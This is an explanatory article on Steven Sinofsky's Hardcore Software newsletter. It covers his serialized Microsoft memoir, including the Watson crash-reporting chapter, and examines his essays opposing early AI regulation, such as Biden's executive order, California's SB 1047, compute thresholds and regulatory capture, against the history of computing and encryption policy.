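# Hardcore Software: Steven Sinofsky's Newsletter and Its Case Against AI Regulation

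## The newsletter, its author and the Microsoft memoir

Hardcore Software is a newsletter by Steven Sinofsky, who ran Microsoft's Windows division until 2012. It appears on Substack, which lets writers email posts to subscribers and charge for them. Sinofsky started it in early 2021 to publish a memoir of the personal computer business in installments, and he finished the memoir in December 2022. Since 2023 he has written there about current technology, including a series of essays arguing that governments are trying to regulate artificial intelligence too early. Those essays draw on his experience at Microsoft, which the memoir describes.

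### Career and the interest of a16z

Sinofsky joined Microsoft in 1989, straight from graduate school, as an engineer on programming tools. He was technical assistant to Bill Gates for a time, then moved to Office, where he worked on six major releases and eventually took charge. Microsoft put him in charge of Windows after the troubled release of Windows Vista. Windows 7 restored the product's reputation under him, but Windows 8, which replaced the Start menu with a full screen designed for touch, did badly. He was president of the Windows division from July 2009 until he resigned on November 13, 2012, according to LittleSis' *Steven Sinofsky*, a profile in a database of business and political ties.

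In August 2013 Sinofsky became a board partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm. CRN's *Former Windows Chief Sinofsky Joins VC Firm Andreessen Horowitz* (2013) quotes him describing the job as representing the firm on the boards of companies it had invested in, when openings came up, without being a full-time member of the firm. The Org's *Steven Sinofsky* lists two such boards, at Tanium and Everlaw. He still held the position in mid-2026, and a16z's *Steven Sinofsky* page carries some of his essays and podcast appearances.

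The firm has a financial stake in AI law because it owns shares in young software companies, and rules that make models more expensive to build or release can lower the value of those shares. Its founders have also spent heavily on elections. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections). The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. The industry argues that fifty separate state regimes would slow development and give China an edge, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

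Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the midterm elections of November 2026. Its biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, though the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First, a rival network that is backed by the AI company Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million on Bores's side. Stan puts AI super PAC spending across both camps at $79 million. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from federal filings that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

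None of this explains Sinofsky's views by itself. He was writing against early AI regulation in 2023, two years before Leading the Future existed. But he had been with a16z for ten years by then, and his conclusions suit the firm. That is a reason to check his factual claims carefully, though it doesn't affect whether an argument from the history of Windows is sound.

### From Learning by Shipping to the printed book

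Sinofsky had blogged at length while at Microsoft, writing for college recruits, for colleagues on the internal network, and for the public during the development of Windows 7 and Windows 8. Less than two months after leaving, he started a new blog, Learning by Shipping. Engadget's *Steven Sinofsky starts a product development blog, continues telling epic-length tales* (2013) reported the launch on January 4, 2013. He hosted the blog on WordPress, and Torque, a site about WordPress, published his explanation of the name. "Shipping" means releasing a product, and he said engineers learn by starting a product, finishing it, getting it to market and revising it in light of the response.

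The blog covered product development and management. Early posts included a report on the CES 2013 electronics show and advice on how a team can work when its members disagree, according to Neowin's coverage of *learning by shipping*. Ubergizmo (2013) quotes Sinofsky's opening statement that the blog would not be about Microsoft's past. He later published under the same name on the blogging platform Medium, and the newsletter's home page still links to both sets of posts.

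He dropped the restriction for the Substack serial. The book was already written and edited when the first installment went out, according to ZDNet's *Sinofsky speaks! Former Microsoft exec to publish memoirs online*. He had researched it by reading the old trade press and installing period software on machines he kept in storage. A subscription cost $10 a month or $100 a year, with a 75 percent discount for anyone who found that too much. He took no advance from Substack. In The Hustle's *Steven Sinofsky is writing his Microsoft story on Substack*, he said he avoided a conventional publisher because people now read in sittings of five or eight minutes, the web has room for pictures and documents, and former colleagues could join in.

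The epilogue appeared on December 4, 2022, after about 115 sections including extras. Sinofsky also read the memoir aloud, and My Podcast Data's *Hardcore Software by Steven Sinofsky (Audio Edition)* lists 109 episodes. A 918-page hardcover followed on July 1, 2024. He sold it at cost and announced in *Hardcore Software is now available in the following formats* that the revised web version was free.

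Post 200, "Writing (Serializing) a Book on Substack", is Sinofsky's account of serializing his memoir, and readers disagreed in the comments about whether it had worked. A former book editor and self-described fan couldn't read the chapters because they were too long and needed cutting. Another reader said the regular emails kept him reading when he would have abandoned a book on a Kindle. Sinofsky conceded the point about length and replied that he had been trying to keep each story in one piece while also showing many exhibits.

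### How the memoir works, and the crash-report chapter

Much of the memoir's value is in the documents it quotes. Its fifteen chapters run in chronological order, from programming tools to Windows 8. Each installment recounts an episode, often a product decision, in the first person, drawing on memos, emails, reviews and remembered conversations. Many open with a quotation from the time, such as Gates's reply in April 1995 to a status report on Office: "I don't know how to read this without getting concerned." Colleagues appear under their email names, so Steve Ballmer, later chief executive, is SteveB. The memoir's title comes from the recruiting advertisement that Sinofsky answered.

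The memoir is one participant's version, and he chose the documents. Paul Thurrott, a journalist who had often clashed with Sinofsky, recommends the book highly in his review, *Hardcore Software by Steven Sinofsky*, but calls it too long and finds its account of Sinofsky's departure "purposefully incomplete". Sinofsky is blunter about Windows 8, opening the epilogue by admitting that the product was a failure. He argues that most of its unpopular decisions were premature, adding that in technology "early is the same as being wrong". His complaint about AI legislation is also about timing.

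Hardcore Software's *061. BSoD to Watson* shows the method at its best. BSoD is the "blue screen of death" that Windows displayed when it failed. In the 1990s PCs crashed constantly and people lost hours of work. Customers who phoned Microsoft read out the codes in the error message, a support engineer typed them in, and the developers got a monthly report. The codes showed where in memory the program had stopped but not what else the machine was doing, so the developers could rarely reproduce the fault. A later diagnostic tool, Dr. Watson, captured more, but a customer typically had to restart with it running, try to crash again, and email the file.

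In December 1998, as the team was fixing the last bugs in Office 2000, an engineer named Kirk Glerum wrote a two-page memo proposing a tool that would automatically contact Microsoft over the internet when a program crashed. If Microsoft had already fixed the bug, the tool would help install the fix. Otherwise, it would send the information developers needed to find the bug. The team built the tool into the next version of Office under the name Watson.

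When a program crashed, Watson saved a small extract of its memory. The extract left out the software's serial number and the network card's address, and the user could inspect every byte that would go to Microsoft. These precautions mattered because few customers at the time trusted Microsoft, and Office had never before connected to the company on its own. A server sorted the reports by program, by the place in memory where the crash occurred and by a few other details. Each group, or "bucket", generally corresponded to a single bug. Developers could see which buckets were growing fastest and go straight from a report to the faulty code.

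About 20 percent of the buckets, or crash types, accounted for more than 80 percent of all crashes, so a modest number of fixes could spare most users most of their trouble. Evidence from outside the memoir supports this. Route Fifty's *Microsoft's Ballmer says 1 percent of software bugs cause 50 percent of errors* (2002) describes an October 2002 letter to customers in which Ballmer gave the same figures and added that 1 percent of bugs caused half of all errors. An Office manager wrote on a Microsoft blog that one bug caused 27 percent of the crashes in one application.

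Ballmer's two figures are also consistent with each other. Sinofsky calls the pattern a Pareto distribution, in which the most troublesome fraction *p* of the bugs causes a share *p*^*k* of the crashes, for some constant *k*. If the top 20 percent of bugs cause 80 percent of the crashes, then 0.2^*k* = 0.8, so *k* is about 0.139. The top 1 percent should then cause 0.01^0.139, or roughly 53 percent.

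The system soon detected bugs in other companies' software. During testing of the new Office, Adobe released an Acrobat update that added a toolbar to Office, and the toolbar crashed. So many testers used Acrobat that the bucket for that crash filled immediately, and Adobe first learned of the bug from Microsoft. The Windows team developed a companion service, and the two merged into Windows Error Reporting. In the Hardcore Software comments, someone who had worked on Watson for ten years at Microsoft recalled support from nearly every part of the company.

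The approach here is to release a product, measure what goes wrong, and fix the most common faults first. In his policy essays, Sinofsky asks lawmakers to do something similar. He objects to preemptive regulation, meaning rules made before anyone has observed the harm they are meant to prevent. Under the Watson model, a legislature would wait for reports of harm and then legislate against the most frequently reported kinds.

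The chapter supports that less strongly than it may seem to. Glerum wrote in his memo that Microsoft already made "every effort" to find crashing bugs before shipping, and complained that the effort fell away afterwards. Watson supplemented the work done before shipping, which continued. It also ranked bugs by how often they occurred, without measuring how much damage each did. That suits failures that are frequent and survivable, and that the maker can repair after release. The Microsoft blog describes a long tail of buckets, each reported by only one person. A bug in that tail would be ranked last even if it did the most damage. Much of the dispute over AI regulation is about whether the serious harms would resemble the common crashes or the rare ones in the tail.

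### The turn to AI policy

The newsletter turned to AI regulation in 2023. Sinofsky's *Sitemap* lists thirteen posts for that year, numbers 200 to 212, and four are about regulating AI. In the title of post 205, he asks whether "being proactive now" is the right first step. Post 206 is about the congressional hearings of May 2023, post 207 about businesses that plead for regulation, and post 211 about President Biden's executive order on AI. He already saw AI as a change on the scale of those he had worked through, and in an interview for Console's *Dev War Stories* he likened it to the arrival of the PC, Windows and the internet.

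He did not become a full-time policy writer. Sinofsky's *Sitemap* for 2024 mixes AI with product design, the government's antitrust complaint against Apple and a list of books to give as presents. The pace also fell, from more than one installment a week during the memoir to about one post a month. In 2026 policy came back to the front, and on November 25 the newest entry in Sinofsky's archive was still post 243, of September 29. The seven posts of the year to that point had drawn these reactions:

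| Post | Date (2026) | Subject | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 237 | January 11 | The CES electronics show | 58 |
| 238 | February 11 | Whether AI will kill the software business | 67 |
| 239 | March 11 | A new Mac, and regrets about Windows 8 | 113 |
| 240 | July 11 | A law school's ban on AI | 35 |
| 241 | July 23 | Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) | 30 |
| 242 | August 30 | AI and computer security | 33 |
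| 243 | September 29 | Government control of AI | 17 |

The essay that looked back to Windows 8 drew more than six times as many likes as the one on government control. Each of the first three posts of the year also drew more likes than any of the four that followed. The memoir's admirers included the technology writer Richard MacManus, who modeled his own serial on it. In *Serializing a Book Online*, he says he never matched its comments and reshares.

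Likes are a rough measure of reach because they leave out people who read the email without clicking like. They also don't show how many people subscribe or whether any subscribers work for a legislature. By late November, the March essay had been up for eight months and the September one for only eight weeks. The Substack count would also miss readers of essays republished elsewhere, such as post 238, which a16z put on its own site.

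## The objections to Biden's executive order and to SB 1047

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and Sinofsky attacked it the same week in post 211. An executive order is a president's directive to federal agencies. It doesn't require a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. Biden used most of this one to assign agencies tasks such as writing guidelines, studying risks, and speeding up visas. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, therefore classes the order as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector.

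*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) set out the main duties on companies in section 4.2. A company building a "dual-use foundation model" had to tell the Commerce Department what it was training, how it protected the model's weights, and what its red-team tests (structured attempts to find flaws) had shown. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The section did not require anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model.

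### Governing by order

Sinofsky's first complaint in post 211, *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, is about procedure. He argues that the drafters of an executive order start with the powers a president already has and look for what they can regulate, when they should be asking what they ought to regulate. They hold no public debate, so nobody can later look up who asked for what. Opponents can challenge the order in court only on whether the president exceeded his authority, not on its merits. The next president can also cancel the order, which Sinofsky compares to building a product under constant threat of a reorganization.

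The order's text supports Sinofsky's objection that it relies on powers created for other purposes. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry in the national defense. He based a separate set of rules, which would make American cloud companies report foreign customers training large models, on emergency powers against foreign hackers. Sinofsky's own example is immigration. He likes the order's help for foreign AI workers, but says Congress should reform immigration for everyone, and predicts that companies will rewrite job descriptions to fit the loophole. The loophole was wider than he suggests, since the visa provisions also cover "other critical and emerging technologies".

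He goes too far in saying that competing interests had no way to weigh in. The order required a public consultation on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. But that consultation came after the order took effect and covered only that topic.

Sinofsky's warning about reversal came true. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records that President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than fifteen months. A later Trump order, published by the Federal Register (2025), had officials review all agency actions taken under Biden's order. Companies that had prepared to comply had reason to feel as Sinofsky predicted, though the reversal also removed a rule he thought harmful.

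The complaint about executive power continued after Biden left office. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, quotes Smith, Microsoft's president, describing Washington's AI policy as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*. Such a request leaves less of a public record than an executive order. Unlike Sinofsky, who wants fewer rules, Smith wants proper ones.

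### The 1981 spreadsheet and the law already on the books

Biden's executive order copied its definition of AI from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. It covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Sinofsky points out that this would include a 1981 spreadsheet that used stock prices fetched by modem to give buy and sell advice. Congress wrote the definition for a law that funded AI research, where a loose definition would at worst waste some money. He argues that in an order meant to restrain AI, the same definition determines which technologies are restrained.

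The spreadsheet easily fits the definition's first sentence. It fits the second less well, which describes systems that turn what they perceive into models "through analysis in an automated manner", because a person typed in the spreadsheet's formulas. More importantly, the definition did not trigger the reporting duty. That duty applied only to dual-use foundation models, a much narrower category that required tens of billions of trained parameters, which no spreadsheet has. The broad wording could still matter where the order told agencies to find uses of AI in their own fields, which is where Sinofsky expected bureaucracies to expand their reach.

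He also thinks existing law already covers the harmful uses of AI. A doctor who makes a bad diagnosis can't escape liability by blaming a computer, and discrimination in lending is illegal whether or not software is involved. Singling out AI would give insurers a reason to raise rates and professionals a reason to avoid using it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, argues more generally that the common law's old, broad rules adapt to new technology better than special regimes, which entrench established firms. Sinofsky has kept to this view. In a July 2026 podcast, according to a16z's summary, he argued that existing laws may already address many of the risks people attribute to AI.

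Biden agreed with part of this. His order states that new technology does not excuse anyone from existing legal obligations, and it told agencies to enforce them. The disagreement is over whether liability is enough. A lawsuit comes after the injury and needs a defendant who can pay, so it works for a misdiagnosis but poorly for an epidemic. Malpractice law also doesn't require a company to tell the government that it is training a model that might help someone start an epidemic. The order's reporting duty was meant to provide that information, and Sinofsky doesn't say which existing law would have done so.

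### What the compute thresholds did

A compute threshold is a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The order had three numerical triggers:

| What it covered | Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Report to Commerce |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | Report to Commerce |
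| A computing cluster in one data center, with links above 100 gigabits per second | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second | Report its existence, location and power |

A cluster running at its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second would reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. It would reach the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, or under 17 minutes. Real training runs take longer because they run well below the theoretical maximum. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower because a smaller model trained on genetic sequences might be dangerous in that one field.

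Sinofsky says his first reaction to these numbers was "where the heck did this come from?" He imagines regulators in the early days of the PC noticing that the biggest spreadsheets had 255 rows, and concluding that anything larger must be too complex for people to understand. In his story, the limit existed because programmers had stored the row number in eight bits, which can only hold values from 0 to 255. Within about five years, better hardware would have made the limit obsolete, but it would still be in the law. Meanwhile, programmers would get around it with what he calls a level of indirection, such as linking several small sheets together. He argues that a hard-coded limit therefore doesn't stop the activity and just pushes engineers into odd designs.

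This is a good argument against using compute as a lasting measure of danger. Regulators care about what a model can do, and an operation count only measures the effort that went into training it. Better training methods get the same ability from fewer operations, so models under the threshold can become more dangerous over time. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one.

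Sinofsky's story is a poor description of the order, though. The spreadsheet law in it forbids row 256, while the order let a company train at 10^27 or 10^28 operations if it told Commerce. The numbers were not fixed either. The Federal Register text directs the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions and then "update as needed on a regular basis"; the printed figures applied only until the Secretary defined them. Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 that kept 10^26 but raised the network speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and it never finished the rule. Sinofsky quotes the thresholds in full but leaves out the sentence just before them, which makes them provisional.

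A reporting threshold can still lead to stricter regulation, and Sinofsky had reason to worry about that. In the same order, Biden asked agencies to take steps toward making safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure. He also asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction.

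### Did the large companies write the rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when established companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Post 211 calls the order "a clear case" of it and offers an analogy. Suppose that in the 1970s people had feared large databases, and the government had let only IBM build them. Everyone else would have had to stay under a size limit or submit to rules too expensive for a small company. Having helped write those rules, IBM would have had a head start and known all the officials.

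Sinofsky had worked out the theory that May in post 207, on businesses that plead for regulation. A company facing regulation usually cooperates grudgingly or fights, but the leading AI companies were asking to be regulated. He attributes this to hubris. Such a company believes that it is far ahead, so new costs will hurt its rivals more, and that it knows where the technology is going, so it can have the rules written around its own plans. The second belief is usually wrong. His example is AT&T, which agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies and keep long distance, treating mobile phones as an afterthought. The settlement fit AT&T's forecast, which turned out to be wrong. On this account, regulatory capture can hurt the company that achieves it and leave everyone else with rules based on its mistake.

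He was responding to congressional hearings held that week, which were also the subject of post 206. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, and an IBM executive as the witnesses at the Senate hearing of May 16. Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful models. Microsoft also proposed licensing, along with a duty on companies to know their customers. Fortune (2023) judged that open-source developers were unlikely to be able to meet that duty, since anyone can download their models. In September, seven weeks before the order, Smith (2023), in *Written Testimony of Brad Smith*, called a bipartisan Senate plan for regulating AI "a strong and positive step".

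Large companies did ask for rules, some of which would have burdened their smaller rivals. Others besides Sinofsky noticed this. The Dispatch's *The Worst Possible Reason to Support New AI Regulation* argues that demand from industry leaders may be the worst reason to regulate, since incumbents have long demanded regulation.

Whether they chose the thresholds is a separate question. Sinofsky writes "I have no idea" about where the numbers came from, then offers as "a good guess" the people who had testified before Congress. Some evidence supports the guess. Altman told the May hearing that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models to regulate, although he would prefer to define the line by capability. A few days later OpenAI asked governments to leave alone models below "a significant capability threshold". Bryson (2023) made the opposite objection to Sinofsky's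 in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, attacking that request as a way of escaping regulation. These statements show that a leading company favored thresholds in general, but not who picked 10^26, and the order gives no source for the figure.

The rule's effect also counts against Sinofsky's argument. In the database story, the size limit falls on everyone except IBM, whereas the order put its duty on whoever trained the largest models and left developers below the threshold alone. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. That fits Sinofsky's suspicion that the numbers would not disturb what the leading companies were already doing. But those companies were also the most likely to cross the threshold next, and a startup able to follow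 them would already have been spending enormous sums on computing.

He also objects to the order's bureaucracy. He counts 29 senior officials who would oversee or contribute to AI regulation under it, and says only the largest companies could deal with so many departments or get the president's deputy chief of staff on the phone. He is right that startups struggle with compliance, but the officials he counts are the members of a White House council set up to coordinate the agencies' work. A company with a model to report would have reported it to one department, Commerce.

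A simple version of the theory does not easily explain the companies' later behavior. By May 2025 Altman was warning senators against AI being "slowed down" by ill-considered regulation, according to Fortune (2025). He also called mandatory government approval before release "disastrous", according to an account quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Thezvi guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. OpenAI's lead may have shrunk, in which case Sinofsky's theory would predict the change. Or the 2023 request may have owed more to the politics of the time than to a plan to shut out rivals.

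Microsoft's position has been steadier. In Euronews' *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life* (2024), Smith said AI should have at least as much regulation as a carton of milk, and he repeated the comparison in October 2026. This time, Constantin reports, he wanted an emergency brake on AI systems that control critical infrastructure, a legal duty to tell the victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems, and government evaluation of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) before release. The brake would sit partly in the cloud infrastructure that models run on, which Microsoft sells. That commercial interest fits Sinofsky's theory. But a company's motive for backing a rule doesn't settle whether the rule is good, and a duty to report break-ins is useful to victims whoever proposes it. Smith has also warned about "onerous administration that would drive up costs",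 according to Windows Central, which noted that Microsoft could absorb such costs and startups might not.

### What the agencies proposed, and who passed the essay on

Sinofsky called it "a safe bet" that by the order's deadlines of 100, 180 or 270 days, agencies would send the White House many recommendations to curtail AI, since none would want to look lax about a terrorist threat. He was particularly worried about open-source models and suspected that established companies wanted to use the order against them.

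Biden had asked the Commerce Department for regulatory recommendations on open-weight models, the subject Sinofsky cared about most. The department's July 2024 report recommended against restricting them at that time. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, build up the ability to evaluate it, and be ready to act if the evidence changed. The reporting rule that Commerce proposed two months later was a new burden, but it required only disclosure. These are two of many responses to the order, so they don't refute the prediction for every agency.

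The essay found readers among opponents of regulation. *Now Biden Wants to Regulate AI*, published by the Committee to Unleash Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group in Washington, called it a "devastating critique" and reprinted its passages on microprocessors and the early internet. The technology writer Ian Betteridge wrote a critical reply, which Bjarnason (2023) shared with his readers in *Ian Betteridge*. Neither response is evidence that a policymaker used the essay, and nothing connects it to Trump's decision to revoke the order.

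### SB 1047 and the objections that carry over

The next large proposal was California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of them. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state attorney general could have sued violators.

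None of the thirteen posts that Sinofsky lists for 2024 is devoted to SB 1047. The arguments below are those of his firm, a16z, and should not be attributed to him. The firm campaigned against the bill publicly and in letters to Wiener. It argued that the thresholds were arbitrary and would burden startups, that lawmakers should punish misuse instead of regulating model development, and that developers would stop publishing open-weight models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them.

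Wiener answered a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator in an open letter in July 2024. He said opponents were wrong to claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee harm, since the criminal penalty applied to lying to the state. Legislators later removed that penalty too. He also said that the cost threshold exempted startups and that the shutdown duty did not cover copies of a model outside the developer's control. His answer on startups is strong for those that train their own models from scratch but weaker for those that build on free models from large companies, because those startups would suffer if a company like Meta decided that publishing its models was too risky.

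Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. This is close to Sinofsky's point that size is the wrong measure. But Newsom also said in the message that the state should regulate AI.

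Much of post 211's procedural case does not apply to SB 1047. Legislators debated and amended the bill in public, companies put their objections on record, and a later governor could not have cancelled it by order. A legislature can also write the rule it wants without relying on a wartime statute. Passage by a legislature would not have satisfied Sinofsky completely. In 2024 he also criticized the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how companies such as Apple run their platforms, while acknowledging that a parliament had voted for it. He complained in *Building Under Regulation* about the European system's deference to the agency.

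Sinofsky's objections to the order's content also apply to SB 1047, one of them more strongly. The bill used the same 10^26 figure, but crossing it would have led to audits, possible lawsuits and a conditional ban on release. That is much closer to the spreadsheet law in his story, although a state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027. His arguments that regulation was too early and that existing law was enough apply unchanged. The capture argument, that regulation would benefit the incumbents, is weaker here because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, and Anthropic gave it only qualified support after amendments.

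Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which has been in force since January 2026. It keeps the 10^26 figure but applies its strictest requirements to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and it drops the ban on risky releases. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes SB 53's requirements as published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same revenue threshold, a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

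These laws are closer to Biden's reporting duty than to SB 1047, and a revenue threshold addresses much of the worry about small companies. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that reporting leads to heavier control. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require such audits.

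## The comparisons with earlier computing, and whether they hold

Sinofsky bases his objections to particular rules on history. He argues that microprocessors, databases and the internet all frightened people when they were new, but governments mostly left them alone and they did far more good than harm. He concludes that governments should leave AI alone until people know what its problems are. In post 211, his attack on Biden's order, he sums up the earlier approach: "We regulated problems we knew about not inventions we hoped to not have."

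The comparisons hold only if governments really refrained from regulating the earlier technologies and AI resembles those technologies in whatever made that restraint safe.

### The precautionary principle

He argues against the precautionary principle, the view that a serious possible harm can justify restrictions before there is proof that it will occur. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a weak form of the principle, which says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures. The strong form requires a developer to show that a product is safe before anyone may use it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong form defeats itself, because restrictions have dangers too and nobody can prove a restriction safe in advance.

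In *Regulating AI*, Sinofsky (2023) concedes that "No one wants to dismiss real risks" but opposes extreme precaution. He also asks whether AI poses a new risk or whether people who have worried about intelligent computers for decades finally want to declare their worries real. In a later post, he calls precaution the main driver of AI regulation and says that regulation "should be rooted in harm". He returned to the subject in the July 2026 podcast, where, according to a16z's summary, he argued that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they fully understand it and risk losing innovation.

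Suppose a harm has probability *p* and would cause losses of *H*, and that an early rule costing *C* would prevent a share *r* of those losses that a later rule would come too late to prevent. Acting early is worthwhile when *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*. In Sinofsky's examples, *r* was small, because people could fix a spreadsheet bug after finding it, and *C* might have been enormous. People who fear an engineered epidemic think *r* is close to 1 for that harm, and the history of spreadsheets can't settle whether they are right.

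### Microprocessors and networks

In post 211, Sinofsky asks what would have happened if officials had limited the speed of microprocessors because they worried that "electronic calculators" would outdo the best human mathematicians. He imagines similar limits on the size and speed of data packets and on how many computers could join a network. He insists that these "are not fantasies", since many people at the time would have liked such rules.

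The United States did limit computers by speed, but only for export. In the 1990s it rated them in millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1998, a company had to notify the government before selling a computer rated above 2,000 to any of about fifty countries, including China, Russia and India. By 1999 a desktop Macintosh was fast enough to fall under the controls, and Apple advertised it as a computer the government had classified as a weapon.

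This supports Sinofsky's point about numerical limits, which hardware overtook within a couple of years. It gives less support to his larger claim, because officials raised the limits several times, so the law did not stay frozen, and the American computer industry flourished throughout. The controls also did not restrict domestic buyers, which makes them much milder than the rule he imagines.

The history of networks fits his account less well. AT&T forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment to its phone lines until the Federal Communications Commission overruled it in 1968. The modem that fetched stock prices for Sinofsky's 1981 spreadsheet depended on that decision. The internet began as a government project, and the National Science Foundation barred most commercial traffic from its backbone until the early 1990s.

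Antitrust cases also shaped the industry. A 1956 settlement kept AT&T out of the computer business and made it license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, without royalties. The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982. IBM began selling software separately from its machines in 1969, which helped create an independent software industry, though historians disagree about how much the suit influenced IBM's decision.

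Sinofsky knows this history. In post 215 he recalls studying the AT&T case at school and, as a college student, being grilled by IBM's lawyers for using an experimental machine. His best answer is that these measures dealt with powerful companies whose conduct was already on record, and that nobody needed a permit to design a chip. That distinction is fair, but it leaves a narrower lesson than the one he draws. American computing grew up with a good deal of regulation, and some of it made room for newcomers.

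### Encryption

Encryption is his best comparison, because the government did try to restrict this new kind of software. Foley (2019) traces the attempt in *Regulating Contested Reality*. Before the 1970s, hardly anyone outside government used encryption. Once businesses wanted to protect networked data and academics began publishing on encryption, the National Security Agency (NSA) tried to slow the research. By 1980, the Justice Department had concluded that applying the arms-export rules to publications was unconstitutional. The NSA settled for voluntary review, and by 1982 researchers had submitted twenty-five papers without problems.

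Products were easier to control. The same arms rules let the Defense Department restrict exports of encryption devices, so American companies had little reason to develop strong products. Foreign companies could read the published research, and they built their own. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but split a copy of each key between two government agencies. Police with a warrant could combine the halves. Most academic researchers objected that a store of keys would attract thieves. Industry leaders agreed to make or sell Clipper products, hoping for looser export rules. An AT&T researcher found a flaw in the system in 1994, and few people used it. In 1996 Clinton took encryption off the munitions list, and by about 2000 the government had largely given up.

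Foley leaves out a detail that helps Sinofsky's case a great deal. To satisfy the export rules, companies shipped foreign versions of their software with deliberately weak keys, often 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher searched through them in eight days on borrowed computers. Web software continued to support weak export keys long after the rules had gone. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers and servers into using them, so rules meant to protect Americans had left them vulnerable too.

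The comparison with encryption has limits. Post 211 calls the policy a temporary ban, but Americans could always use strong encryption at home. Clinton also made the 1996 change by executive order, which post 211 condemns as a way of making policy. Encryption was also harder to control than frontier AI, because anyone with a published paper and a computer could write the software. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of scarce chips, which governments can track, but tracking chips no longer gives them that control over an open-weight model once it is released.

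The dispute over encryption has never really ended. *Out of the box* (Grossman, 2026) reports that a British tribunal has ordered the government to acknowledge its secret demand that Apple put a backdoor into its encrypted storage. The demand had been public knowledge for nearly two years.

Post 243, *Government(s) Controlling AI Sounds Safer, But…*, published on September 29, 2026, applies this history to AI. Sinofsky writes in his summary that the US government has a record of controlling technology and also abusing it, with encryption as his first example. He doesn't identify the government measure he is answering in the title or summary, and there were several possibilities in 2026. In the spring the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. In June the Commerce Department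 invoked export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in every country. Weeks later officials pressed OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Stan (2026), in *Brad Smith*, reports that both restrictions had eased by July 9. The White House's request that both companies hold back models came in September, the same month as the post.

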